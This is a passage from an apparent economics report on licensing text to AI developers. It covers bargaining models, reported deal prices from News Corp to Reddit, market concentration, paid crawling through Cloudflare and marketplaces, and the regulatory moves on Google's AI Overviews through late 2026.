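As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains with the AI firm for all the writers at once. A high price per unit of effort would not be enough. In the example of the original writer, a price of 1 would lead to the best level of effort, but the firm would pay 1 for text worth 1. Because it would also have to pay a share of the intermediary's running costs, it would lose money and refuse the deal.

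Paying only a lump sum has the opposite fault, because it doesn't reward effort. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* similarly argues that one-off buy-outs leave writers with no reason to keep records of where the data came from.

The intermediary therefore uses a two-part payment, with a price per unit high enough to get the best level of effort and a fixed sum that divides the gain. In the example, the firm pays 1 per unit, the writer works at h = 1, and the gain net of her effort is 0.5. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and would otherwise earn nothing, each should end up with 0.25. The writer therefore pays the intermediary a fixed fee of 0.25, which it passes to the firm as a rebate. In other cases, the writer can receive the fixed sum.

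She now earns twice what she did when the firm set the price, and the firm earns the same as before. This arrangement is fragile because, if the writers were any stronger, the firm would do better to approach them one by one, as the developer did when it broke up the block of archives. The intermediary has to attract enough members and keep them. Dai and colleagues leave open whether writers would join without a legal obligation, and say that such a body would probably need an exemption from antitrust law.

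When there are many writers, the intermediary divides their joint gain according to what each contributes. It calculates how the gain grows as everyone's effort rises together from zero to the best level, and credits each writer with the growth that comes from their own effort. Original writers get the largest shares because their text adds something the others' text does not.

Dai and colleagues' proposal is better read as a benchmark than as a plan. It assumes that the intermediary acts faithfully for its members and knows how original each writer is, how much effort went into each text, what that effort costs and what everyone could earn elsewhere. In practice, it would have to find out that the weekly's reporter attended the school-board meeting and that a blogger merely reworded her story, which is the same problem the certifier faces. Dai and colleagues also expect trouble with prices.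 The intermediary could at first use what readers have long paid for similar text, but if AI firms became the main buyers, there would be no other market to take prices from.

### Selling to a competitor

Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, find cases in which a publisher would pay to hand over its text to a chatbot rather than charge for it, even though sharing the text may help a rival for its own readers.

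In one model, a content firm decides what fraction of its data to share, and an AI firm then decides how much to buy from outside experts. Readers go to the AI firm if it has what they want from either source. Suppose all readers together are worth 1 to either firm, and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. If the content firm shares nothing, the AI firm buys the full set, wins every reader and earns 0.68, while the content firm earns nothing.

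If the content firm shares 68% of its data, the AI firm already has most of what readers want, and further expert data would bring in only as much as it costs. The AI firm therefore doesn't buy any, and the content firm keeps 32% of the readers. Even if sharing costs the content firm 0.1 per unit, or 0.068 in total, it is left with about 0.25.

The bargaining rule gives the same result. The AI firm can earn 0.68 with or without a free licence, so its gain, G, is 0. Licensing saves the content firm 0.32, so its loss, L, is −0.32. The price must therefore lie between −0.32 and 0. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* reaches a similar conclusion about a specialist firm that shares data with a larger intruder, because sharing makes the intruder depend on the specialist and compete less fiercely.

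The result depends on the AI firm being able to buy a substitute cheaply. If experts cost more than the readers were worth, the AI firm's threat to hire them would not be credible, and the content firm would share only if the payment covered the readers it lost. The school-board story, which outsiders can't recreate, is closer to this case. Taitler and colleagues also assume that the price per unit is fixed in advance, that the AI firm must take everything on offer, and that there is only one firm of each kind. In their main version, experts' data can fully replace the publisher's. When the two sources overlap less, a deal that pays the publisher can benefit both sides.

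Even when creators are paid well for training data, AI may displace more of their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to Shutterstock, that sells two creators' work alongside AI-generated content trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training, the weaker creator stays only while her own work sells, so the platform prices creators' work low enough to keep her. If it has to share its AI income, her share is enough to keep her, and the platform raises the price of creators' work until hers no longer sells. The quality and price of the AI content are the same either way. Both creators earn more when the platform shares its AI income, but customers are worse off.

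A newspaper that came to depend on licence fees would have few subscribers left when its contract came up for renewal. It would then have little to lose by licensing again, which would lower the minimum fee it would accept, and it could hardly afford to delay a deal.

### Which side the conditions favour

Greater dependence on verified text would not by itself give gatekeepers a larger share. If the open web became so unreliable that the three regional archives were worth twice as much to the developer, separate owners could together collect 75 instead of 37.5. The developer would keep 100 instead of 50, which is still 57% of the total. The split changes only if the archives become harder to replace or the owners stop selling separately.

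Developers therefore have more bargaining power over text that many outlets carry, particularly when they already hold similar text and the sellers need money soon. Gatekeepers have more when they alone have a text, when they sell as a block whose members can't make separate deals, or when they control a step that no developer can avoid. The weekly is the only source for some of its stories, but those stories are worth so little to a developer that the fees for a few hours of a lawyer's time could use up the gain from a licence.

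An aggregator such as a forum is in a better bargaining position because it sells many people's text together. Its users would be as interchangeable as the archives if they sold their posts one by one. If an aggregator paid each of the three archive owners the 12.5 they could have earned alone and resold the collection for 87.5, it would keep 50 for combining the archives.

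## Who has been paid so far, and how much?

Nearly all the licence fees on public record have gone to owners and aggregators rather than writers. Nobody outside the companies knows the full amount, because most buyers and sellers keep their prices secret.

### Two lists of deals

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* lists 73 publicly reported data deals, most of them from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, and Google, the next most frequent named buyer, in six. Sixteen deals have a published price. Only six of the 73 share revenue with the people or firms that supplied the material.

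The published prices add up to $677.3 million, but about a quarter of that was for stock images and medical records. The text deals come to roughly $500 million, half of it from News Corp's contract with OpenAI. The total also adds five years of News Corp's fees to one year of Reddit's. Four of the 73 entries are marked as involving litigation, and at least one of these, between the *New York Times* and OpenAI, is a lawsuit without a licence.

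The six revenue-sharing deals do less for writers than their number suggests. Three are for images, voices and music. The only one with a published amount gives HarperCollins authors $2,500 a book. Others pay publishers, who may not pass anything on to their staff. One buyer, the start-up ProRata, promises publishers a share of its income. Rob Kelly, who once ran licensing for a magazine company and now keeps a log of AI deals, believes ProRata's publishers have yet to receive anything, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

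Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the terms of 24 major deals. They say that seven pay the original creators and the other 17 reward only intermediaries. Their table is less definite, since fewer than half of its rows have a plain "no" for whether creators are paid. Some are unclear, and in others the question hardly applies, as with the sale of a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The evidence on text is more consistent, as neither list records any payment to News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users or Wiley's researchers from the deals that covered their work.

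The two lists also give different figures for some sellers. Wiley's income from AI licences is $44 million in one and $23 million in the other, perhaps because the lists cover different contracts. Several of the known prices come from reports that companies had to give shareholders, so privately owned publishers are probably under-represented.

### What different kinds of text have cost

The prices below come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, except for the $65 million sale, which is from the longer list.

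| Text | Seller and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp and OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| News, recipes and sport | *New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Magazines | Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) and OpenAI | at least $16 million a year, plus a variable part |
| Forum posts | Reddit and Google | about $60 million a year |
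| Books | HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a title |
| Academic work | Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | about $10 million |
| Academic work | Taylor & Francis and an unnamed buyer | $65 million |
| Homework answers | Chegg and unnamed AI companies | $11 million in half a year |

These sums have little to do with the amount of text. At $5,000 a title, an 80,000-word book costs about 6 cents a word. The *Times* publishes nearly 100,000 words a day by Sag and Yu's estimate, so Amazon pays 55 to 68 cents for each new word, although its fee covers older articles too. At that rate, a weekly that printed 20,000 words an issue would earn more than $570,000 a year, which no developer would pay. Besides the text, Amazon is buying a famous name for Alexa to cite and a contract with a publisher that has shown it will sue.

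AI developers pay for books by the title, which suits publishers because they must split each fee with a different author. For news and forum posts, they usually pay a flat fee that covers everything for a few years. As far as the published terms show, News Corp's fee doesn't depend on how many people use ChatGPT or how much OpenAI uses the articles. OpenAI pays part of that fee in credits for its services, which it can supply for less than the credits' face value. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that credits tie the seller to the buyer, because a publisher that builds its systems on OpenAI's models will find it expensive to leave.

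The largest payment is Anthropic's settlement of book authors' claims over pirated copies. In September 2025 it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of half a million works. That is more than twice the sum of the published prices in the list of 73 deals. The settlement compensates authors and publishers for past copying and requires Anthropic to delete the files, so it isn't a market price for books. It probably still affects that price, since any publisher now selling a book licence can point to what a developer paid for copying without one.

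### The deals of late 2026

Anthropic's licence with the Associated Press, signed just before the American midterm elections, let its assistant Claude use the agency's polling data to answer questions on election night. Ehsan reports that neither side disclosed the price or length of the deal, and it is unclear whether the licence covers the agency's archive or its election results. In August, media executives had said that Anthropic had no plans to license publishers' content. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Anthropic among the buyers of Wiley's scientific text, much of which is behind a paywall, so the company had already paid for some writing.

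In December 2025, Meta signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. By March 2026 it had also signed a three-year deal with News Corp, worth up to $50 million a year. Condé Nast has now signed too, at an undisclosed price (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). A People Inc. executive described the company's agreement with Meta as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee. People Inc. earned $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026, with Meta and Apple News as significant contributors.

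Meta has a commercial reason to want trustworthy text. Its assistant, Muse, reached 10 million American downloads in 40 days and launched in Britain in November, with retailers among its partners. Davies quotes the publishing consultant David Buttle, who thinks Condé Nast's writing about products could support Meta's shopping features.

Fees are much lower elsewhere. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running record of deals and lawsuits kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, cites estimates of $5 million a year for OpenAI's deal with the publisher of the *Times of India* and $3 million for its deal with the Indian Express Group. These are India's two largest newspaper groups. A smaller advertising market and a weaker threat of costly lawsuits may each explain part of the difference.

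Publishers often sign with one AI company and sue another. CNN has licences with Google and Meta and is suing Perplexity. News Corp has licences with OpenAI and Meta and is suing Brave, a browser company that it accuses of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a licence. More than 30 American local newspaper companies, with 400 titles between them, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are the worst placed, because they lack the lawyers that large publishers have and, unlike small publishers, which mostly want readers to find them, have little to gain from being found.

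### From training to grounding

Kelly had logged 99 deals by September 2026, and they suggest that what developers buy has changed since 2024. The vast majority of deals announced that year included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals, and rights to use text when a model answers a question are catching up.

The shift may be smaller than those figures imply, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it. Many contracts cover both uses. Amazon's lets Alexa summarize the *Times* and lets Amazon train on it. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told investors that buyers use its posts for training, for teaching models how to talk, for grounding and as a search index. The log also counts the number of deals, not their value.

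Still, there are good reasons to expect some shift from paying for training to paying for grounding. A developer that trained on the weekly's archive in 2025 has less reason to pay for the same stories in 2026. It may want them for its next model, but whether it can reuse its copies depends on the contract. Grounding uses the old stories, along with this week's, each time someone asks a question, so the publisher can charge again each year. The American rulings of 2025, which favoured training, are another reason to expect the shift. Kelly doubts that demand for training text is over, because people keep recording more of the world.

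Some sellers now ask for customers as well as cash. Yelp's deal with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so a question about plumbers can become a sales lead for Yelp. Kelly calls this licensing content to commerce. He expects the *Times* to settle with OpenAI on similar terms, selling subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers. Unlike with a flat fee, a publisher paid this way would gain when more people used the assistant, but it would also depend on the developer to keep showing the button.

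### Reddit

Reddit is a large seller of data licences, but it doesn't publish its licence income separately. The nearest figure is "other revenue", which Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes as including data licensing, so licence income can't be higher than the amounts given here. Other revenue was $36 million out of $585 million in total in the third quarter of 2025. It was $43 million out of $805 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reddit (2026), and $48 million out of $895 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026) in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Other revenue grew by a third in a year, but its share of the total fell from about 6% to 5% because advertising grew faster.

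Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, which is around a third of the quarterly total. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* puts Reddit's licence income up to early 2024 at $203 million. That is more likely the total value of multi-year contracts, because Reddit's quarterly licence income is far too small for it to have received that much by then.

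The people who wrote the posts received nothing. They added about a billion posts and comments in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to 26 billion. Other revenue came to 4.3 cents for each new item. If Reddit had given its users half of that, someone who wrote 100 comments in those three months would have earned $2.15. That is too little for any one user to bargain over, and the cost of paying it out could use up much of it.

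On July 30, 2026, Reddit reported strong results but no new licences, and the next day its shares fell 21%, the steepest one-day drop since it went public in 2024. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall to the missing deals. PPC Land's *Reddit ad revenue hits 762 million* (2026) points instead to slow growth in American users and unsteady traffic from search engines. Reddit has about 207 million shares, so the fall erased around $7.7 billion in market value, about 45 times its annual other revenue at the second-quarter rate. The missing licences could explain the whole fall only if investors had expected fees many times larger than the present ones.

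Both explanations apply to Google, which pays Reddit for its posts and also sends it many of its visitors. Google increasingly answers questions itself, in AI Overviews at the top of its search results and in a chat-like service called AI Mode. "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit," Huffman told investors in July. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) connected the remark with rumours of a break between the companies, and Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* suggests that Reddit might give up the fee. An analyst on the July call expected renewals to come due early in 2027. Asked whether Reddit might stop licensing to Google and OpenAI, Huffman said the range of outcomes was wide. He treated training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as separate decisions, and said that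 other companies also wanted the data.

By October the loss of visitors was worse. Reddit warned that its daily audience of 130 million could shrink by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year. Its shares fell 36% in a week, Schwartz (2026) reports in *Reddit Stock Drops Over 33% After Declining Google Search Traffic*. Huffman blamed AI Mode and AI Overviews, but some of the lost traffic had come from Reddit's machine-translated pages, even though the company presents itself as a refuge from the automated web. Schwartz quotes the search analyst Glenn Gabe, who found that tens of millions of these pages had lost ground after Google changed its rankings in May and June.

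In the third quarter Reddit earned $847 million from advertising, and the people who log in or use its app bring in more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. If the others make up half of the daily audience, or 65 million people, and bring in the remaining 20%, each is worth about $2.60 a quarter. By this rough estimate, losing 13 million of them would cost Reddit about $34 million a quarter, more than twice the fee Google pays it.

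Giving up the licence would not by itself bring those people back, since Google was showing Reddit's pages in search results long before they signed it. Reddit's stronger move is to restrict access. *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company plans to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read. That would make its posts harder to take without paying, but it would also turn away casual readers, some of whom would have later written posts. Reddit also has to stop buyers from getting the posts some other way. Tobitt reports that a judge has let Reddit proceed with a claim that Perplexity used outside scrapers to get around Reddit's access controls.

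### Rent, compensation or insurance?

A fee is economic rent to the extent that the text would have been written without it. It is compensation for lost traffic if the seller loses readers by signing, and insurance if the buyer pays to avoid a lawsuit. One payment can be all three, because the first two depend on the seller's situation and the third on the buyer's reason for paying.

Reddit's licensing fees are almost entirely rent, because its users write for free and advertising more than covers the cost of running the site. News Corp's fees are mostly rent too, at least for now, because subscribers and advertisers already paid for the articles. OpenAI and Meta together may pay News Corp up to $100 million a year, about 1% of its revenue. If nearly all of that is profit, as Kelly's experience of licensing suggests, it could make up perhaps a tenth of the company's earnings.

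Ehsan notes that the Associated Press, by contrast, earns most of its revenue from licensing, so fees from AI companies help pay for new reporting much as fees from newspapers do. Its polling data also cost money to collect and would lose most of their value within days of the election, so a fee for them looks more like an ordinary price.

Compensation for lost readers explains less of these payments than publishers' complaints suggest. If readers can get the same answers from a chatbot that uses other sources, a newspaper loses them whether or not it signs a licence, so the fee doesn't make up for a loss it could have avoided by refusing. Most known fees are also flat, so they don't rise when referrals fall. Terms like Yelp's come closer to compensation because they replace some of the lost visits with new customers.

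The case for seeing licences as insurance against lawsuits is strongest for books, where the Anthropic settlement indicated how much losing could cost, and for news publishers able to sue. *Folha* dropped a lawsuit in exchange for a licence, and Kelly thinks OpenAI will want to settle with the *Times* before it sells shares to the public. Suing is expensive, though, and Ehsan reports that the *Times* booked $4 million in AI litigation costs in its latest quarterly results. If it spent that much every quarter, the total would be $16 million a year, most of what Amazon pays it.

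Protection against copyright suits doesn't explain every payment. Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts to enforce, and polling figures are facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Legal risk alone also doesn't explain why Meta signed seven publishers in December 2025, six months after winning its own fair-use case. The ruling was narrow enough that Meta may still have wanted protection, but it also needed current news for its products.

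Renewals should make it easier to tell how much developers are paying for the text and how much for protection from lawsuits. Suppose an appeals court rules that training is fair use, and a publisher's next contract falls from $50 million a year to $20 million. Most of the $30 million difference would have been for legal protection, unless the developer had found a substitute for the articles in the meantime. If the court ruled the other way, the fee could rise even though the articles were no better.

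## Who controls the supply and the points of access?

The price a gatekeeper can charge at the next renewal depends partly on how many rivals it has. Developers deal with two layers of gatekeepers, the owners of text and the services through which crawlers reach it. Either layer can be concentrated without the other. The weekly newspaper is one of thousands of owners, but if it uses Cloudflare, every crawler that wants the school-board story must go through that one company.

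### Measuring concentration

Economists usually start with market shares and combine them in the Herfindahl index, which squares each seller's percentage share and adds up the squares. Four sellers with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one seller has 70% and three have 10% each, the index is 5,200, because squaring gives large shares extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a thousand equal sellers score 10. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

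For the owners of text, the index depends on which contracts are public. Four well-known annual fees are Reddit's $60 million from Google, News Corp's $50 million from OpenAI, the *New York Times*'s $25 million from Amazon (the top of the reported range) and People Inc.'s $16 million from OpenAI. If these were the whole market, the index would be about 3,060. If another 100 publishers each earned $1 million a year under unannounced contracts, it would be about 1,120, well below the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth. Kohl's *On Neutral Ground*, an opinion piece for an advertising trade site, puts AI companies' licensing commitments in 2025 alone at $2.9 billion, but doesn't explain the estimate. That is more than four times the total of the published prices in the list of 73 deals.

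Revenue shares are also a poor measure of how much developers rely on each owner. Measuring that reliance requires knowing how often a model's answers draw on each owner's text, and only the developers have those records.

The boundaries of the market matter even more. If the market is reports on the closing of one town's school, the weekly has all of it, and the index is 10,000. If the market is English-language news, the weekly's share is close to zero. The right boundary depends on what a developer could use instead. Almost any local story will do for training, but a developer grounding an answer about that school may need the weekly's reports.

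Market shares are easier to find for the points of access than for the supply of text, and some are much larger. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, puts Google's share of general searches in the UK at more than 90%. That share alone brings the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares, above 8,100 for search. Cloudflare's share of the web, a little over 20%, contributes only about 400 to the index for network firms. Calculating that index in full would also require its rivals' shares, measured the same way, and the share of sites that use no network firm.

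Even with complete figures, an index for one market would not show the advantage of a company that is active in several. Radsch distinguishes between the data a company holds, its power to set terms for other people's access, and the new data it collects as people use its products. Google has its own search records, receives more than 500 hours of YouTube video a minute, and licenses Reddit's posts. It has also told other companies that training on YouTube's material breaks the site's terms.

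### The paid few and the unpaid majority

In *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths* (2026), Radsch and her colleague Karina Montoya studied the owners and intermediaries. They held more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, other creators and licensing start-ups, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. They divide the market into three tiers: direct deals between large AI companies and well-known publishers, a layer of intermediaries, and the majority of publishers and creators, who earn nothing.

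Few publishers have direct deals with AI developers. Price (2026) reports in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* that OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers and that Perplexity's programme includes about 20 outlets. Buyers cause some of this concentration. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. That makes sense if archives are interchangeable, but it means a country's second-largest newspaper may get no offer.

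More publishers are being paid for AI licensing, at least in Britain, where a report summarized in the Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026) forecasts that the number of publishers active in it will almost double in 2026. But a publisher counts as active whether it earns $50 million or $500.

Direct deals once seemed to bring publishers readers as well as fees. In TollBit's data, the rate at which AI users clicked through to publishers' sites fell during 2025 from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with deals, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Writing for Brookings, Radsch concludes that the advantage of having a deal had essentially disappeared. The gap did shrink from 8 percentage points to 1, but publishers with deals still had nearly five times the others' rate, down from 11 times. Some of that advantage may never have come from the deals,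 because AI companies sign famous publishers, and people are more likely to click on a name they know.

AI companies also crawl many more pages than they send back readers. Price reports that OpenAI crawls about 1,700 pages for each visitor it sends, Anthropic 73,000 and Perplexity 369. AI products supply only 0.04% of the visits that publishers receive from other sites. A publisher therefore loses almost no readers by refusing these companies' crawlers, which makes its refusal credible. But most of these companies can find the same news elsewhere.

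### What older archives have charged

AI licences are too new to show how prices change over decades, but academic publishers and legal databases have sold access to large archives for much longer.

*The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* (Larivière, Haustein and Mongeon, 2015) found that the five largest publishers' share of papers in the natural and medical sciences rose from about 20% in 1973 to 53% in 2013. Researchers write and review these papers, usually without payment from the publisher, much as Reddit's users write its posts. According to the Association of Research Libraries, American research libraries paid about three times as much per journal in 2003 as in 1986, while consumer prices rose by about two thirds. Elsevier, the largest of the publishers, belongs to RELX, whose scientific division reported an adjusted operating margin of about 38% in 2023.

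Publishers later began selling online access to all their journals as a bundle. *Evaluating Big Deal Journal Bundles* (2014), by Bergstrom, Courant and colleagues, used the contracts to show that a bundle cost much less than its journals would separately, but that its price differed drastically between universities. The publishers did not post these prices, so a librarian couldn't tell whether a neighbouring university was paying half as much. Prices for AI licences are also kept secret.

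The Herfindahl index would barely reflect this power. Five publishers that each have a tenth of all papers add only 500 points to it in total. They can charge high prices because a doctor who needs the results of a particular trial can't read a different trial instead, so a university has to buy from all five. Publishers may have less power over AI developers than over libraries, because a model can learn the trial's result from a free early draft, a review article or a news report. Libraries also gained bargaining power as free copies spread. The University of California went without an Elsevier contract for two years before it signed a new one in 2021.

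Legal databases show how a seller can gain power over text it doesn't own. Anyone may copy American judges' opinions for free, but lawyers had long cited them by the page numbers in volumes published by West, the company behind Westlaw. When its rival Lexis planned to show those page numbers on screen, West sued. A federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the plan in 1986, and Lexis later took a licence. Another appeals court ruled in 1998 that copyright did not protect the page numbers. For about a decade, the owner of a citation standard could charge a competitor for using it. If developers ever had to use one company's certificates or crawler signatures, that company could gain similar power.

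Control over delivery may not last either. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) points out that researchers increasingly ask AI systems to find and summarize papers instead of reading them. It compares this with music after the file-sharing service Napster, when people listened more than ever but record sales collapsed, until services such as Spotify found a way to charge again.

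### Blocking and paid crawling

When a site uses Cloudflare, a crawler's request reaches Cloudflare's servers before the site's own. Cloudflare tries to identify the crawler from the name it gives, its internet address and, in some cases, a digital signature. It then admits, refuses or charges the crawler, depending on the site owner's rule. If the crawler has to pay, Cloudflare first sends it the price. If its operator has agreed to pay that much, the crawler repeats the request, and Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

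In mid-2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. Defaults matter because many site owners never change them. If 1,000 new sites join and 900 of their owners never open the settings, the default determines whether those 900 sites admit or refuse AI crawlers. One company's choice of default can therefore withdraw more sites than years of negotiation could bring under contract. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Radsch recounts that several start-ups told her a market would be hard to build while the supply stayed free.

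Washington Monthly's *Cloudflare Whitepaper* (2026) compares this with the early days of online advertising, when automated systems with global reach were especially valuable to local newspapers and start-up publications. Google later bought DoubleClick, one of the leading systems, and in April 2025 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the market that connects publishers with advertisers. Radsch fears paid crawling will develop the same way.

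The comparison holds better for developers than for publishers. A publisher unhappy with Cloudflare can move to a rival such as Fastly, so Cloudflare has a reason to treat publishers well. But a developer that wants the weekly's story can't choose which network firm the weekly uses. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Even fierce competition for publishers does little to lower the fees network firms charge crawlers, and the firms may use some of that income to attract more publishers.

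A refusal works only if the crawler respects it or the network firm recognizes the crawler. Many sites still rely on robots.txt, which is only a request. In *Why the AI revolution needs tollbooths* (2025), a founder of TollBit says that AI companies ignored 3.3% of such requests at the end of 2024 and 13% by the end of March 2025. The Open Markets Institute gave almost the same figures in 2026 as a rise over the previous six months, which makes them look more recent than they are. TollBit sells an alternative to robots.txt, so it has an interest in the result, although the count probably misses bots that pose as human readers. About 300 publishers asked Congress in September 2026 to ban such bots, according to *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some AI companies also maintain that an assistant need not follow robots.txt when it fetches a page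 for a user, an exception that could grow to cover most grounding.

### Marketplaces and their cuts

Marketplaces take very different shares. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that TollBit charges publishers nothing while ProRata keeps 50%. The interviewer quoted a range of 30% to 50% from the study. App stores are also known for taking 30%.

A marketplace fee charged to the developer can cost the publisher as much as one taken from the publisher's share. Suppose a developer will pay at most 1 cent for a page. If the marketplace keeps 30% of the price, the publisher receives 0.7 cents. If the marketplace instead adds 0.3 cents to the publisher's price, the publisher can charge at most 0.7 cents. TollBit's "free" service may therefore still cost publishers money. Tech Policy Press' *Startup Aims to Help Publishers Collect Fees From AI Companies* reported that TollBit would take a cut of what it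 collects.

A marketplace's cut also raises the price at which reporting covers its cost. In the earlier example, five developers had to pay $60 each to cover the $300 cost of the school-board story. With a 30% cut, each has to pay about $86, and with a 50% cut, $120. For text that would exist anyway, the cut mostly moves rent from the publisher to the marketplace.

A marketplace earns its share if it finds buyers that the publisher couldn't reach, and most small publishers can't negotiate with OpenAI. It also earns something for delivery. TollBit lets a publisher that has already signed a direct deal enter the contract's terms and set the price per page to zero, so that TollBit only delivers the text. Some direct deals in the study's top tier therefore depend on companies in the second tier.

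Unlike most of the start-ups, Microsoft and Amazon also use text in their own assistants. Microsoft's marketplace opened with eight invited publishers. According to MediaPost, Amazon was telling publishers in February 2026 that it planned one too. Kohl objects to Microsoft's plan to pay for the "demonstrated value" of text, arguing that a buyer should not also measure what it owes. When Copilot is the buyer, Microsoft would be paying any commission to itself, so it gains from every dollar it doesn't credit to a publisher. ProRata has a similar conflict because it runs its own answer engine, though it gives publishers a fixed half.

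The weekly can join several marketplaces at once because selling its text in one doesn't stop it from selling the same text in another. This should push commissions down. But if Copilot buys only through Microsoft's marketplace, the weekly has to accept Microsoft's terms to reach Copilot. Start-ups can offer better terms but have fewer customers. Most depend on venture capital, and Radsch expects the large technology companies to buy some of them. In Digiday, Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, was more positive about Microsoft and described buying text piece by piece as a healthy experiment.

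Radsch and Montoya call the publishers' position a "double bind". AI products reduce the traffic publishers depend on, which pushes them towards licensing income, but some of the companies behind those products also run licensing channels. Microsoft is one such company. Cloudflare and TollBit are not, because neither became a gatekeeper by taking publishers' readers. Google puts the most pressure on publishers, as it supplies about 85% of their visits from other sites by Radsch's figures.

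### Google's crawler

Google's search crawler also collects pages for AI Overviews. The Google-Extended setting doesn't cover these summaries, which Google treats as part of search. A publisher that wanted to keep its text out of them had to accept links without preview text in ordinary results, or leave search. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler and lose only a few readers, but for many publishers blocking Google's would be close to shutting down their sites.

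In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI features in search, using a law that lets it set rules for companies with a strong and lasting position in a digital market. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* reports that the rule also lets publishers refuse the use of their text for training and fine-tuning Google's models, and requires Google to credit sources clearly and report how users engage with them. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) says Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027, and must publish a compliance report every six months. Google is testing the controls with some British sites before offering them worldwide. Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out* quotes its promise that opting out won't affect a site's ranking in ordinary results. A CMA rule on fair ranking, also from June,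 gives the regulator a way to enforce that promise.

The right to refuse is worth less when other publishers don't refuse. 陳 cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time. Suppose 1,000 people search for a national news story. Publishers get 150 visits in total without a summary and about 90 with one. If a single newspaper opts out, Google can write the summary from its competitors' reports, so the newspaper loses its share of the clicks inside the summary and regains none of the lost visits. The 150 visits would return only if enough publishers refused together. The weekly is in a better position on the school closure, since its refusal alone could leave Google with little to summarize. The gap Pew found may overstate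 the loss, because people may click less anyway after the kinds of searches that trigger summaries.

The British rule also doesn't set a price. The CMA may take further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value, according to Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control*. In France, a press association asked the competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews, soon after a July ruling against Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*).

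The European Commission has been asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc (2026), *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In October, five French publisher groups added evidence from the July launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo (2026), *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Fines in the Commission's investigation can reach 10% of Google's worldwide revenue. The EU also ordered Google in July to share search data with rivals (Euronews (2026), *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*). Over time, this order could weaken Google's hold on publishers if rival search engines sent them more readers.

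American publishers have had less help. According to Radsch, the federal judge who found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search did not treat its use of publishers' text for AI as part of the same problem when he decided on remedies. American publishers may still get the opt-out if Google extends the British controls worldwide, but no American court requires Google to offer it.

### How publishers have organized

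The BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News founded Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including the *New York Times* and the *Economist*. SPUR doesn't sell licences, and its members still make their own deals. David Buttle, its co-founder, told the Reuters Institute that publishers are fragmented while the other side is "a handful of players with endless resources".

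SPUR's first standard, published in October, gives developers a way to record when a system retrieves an article, uses it in an answer, cites it or displays it, and to send those records to the publisher. These records would provide much of the missing data on concentration. They would also help publishers bargain, since a publisher that knows its articles appear in a million answers a month can ask for a price per answer. But sending the records is voluntary, and developers whose products depend most on a few publishers have the least reason to do it.

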